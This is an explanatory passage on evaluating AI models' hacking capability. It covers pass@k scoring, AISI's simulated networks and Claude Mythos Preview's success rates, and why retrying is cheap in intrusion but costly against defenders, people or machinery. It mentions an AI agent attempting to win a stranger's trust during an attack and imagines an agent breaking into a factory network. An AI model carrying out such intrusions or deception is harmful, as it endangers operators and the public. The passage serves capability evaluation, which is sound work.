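Testers have to decide whether one success in several attempts is enough. When OpenAI tested its o1 model in 2024, it gave the model twelve attempts at each hacking challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt worked. This score, called pass@12, suits an attacker who loses little by failing. Hacking challenges also have a reliable verifier, because the secret string a model submits is either correct or not.

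AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated network that takes 32 steps to complete, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. In May, the institute raised the number of successes to 6 of 10, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News*. Mythos also became the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system and which it had failed to complete a month earlier.

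The table applies the usual estimates to groups of three attempts on "The Last Ones".

| Result | One attempt succeeds | At least one of three succeeds | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (April) | 30% | 71% | 0.8% |
| 6 of 10 (May) | 60% | 97% | 17% |

The improvement from three to six could be chance, since there were only ten attempts each time, but the success on "Cooling Tower" makes real progress more likely.

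Even the one-attempt figures allow for many retries, because within a single attempt an agent can send a command, see it fail and send another. The networks in the April test had no active defenders and no software to detect intruders, so the agent was in the top row of the lockout table, where a failure only wastes time. Pass@k adds more retries by counting a success if any of several attempts works, with no penalty for the ones that fail. This describes an attack on a badly guarded company fairly well. Against a company that reacts to failed attempts, both the one-attempt and pass@k scores are too high, and nobody can tell by how much until testers add defenders and count the alarms each attempt sets off.

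### Where failure costs more

Retrying is unusually easy in computer intrusion. A failed attempt can take less than a second and use up no materials, and the attacker can make it from another country under a false name. Physical operations rarely have these advantages. Someone who could make only one physical attempt a day would need 48 years to make 17,600. Each failure might also waste equipment or expose an accomplice, and it would leave evidence that nobody can delete.

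Even an online attack can be harder to retry when it involves deceiving people. A maintainer who has caught one false identity will check the next more carefully, whereas a server usually handles the thousandth request much like the first. In AISI's incident, the agent failed at the step where it had to win a stranger's trust, although a few attempts by one model are weak evidence that such steps are generally hard.

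An attack on machinery combines steps that an agent can retry with steps that it may not be able to. An agent might spend weeks getting into a factory's network by trial and error. But if it then gave the machines a wrong command, the operators might notice the effect, disconnect the network and run the plant by hand, leaving the agent no second attempt.
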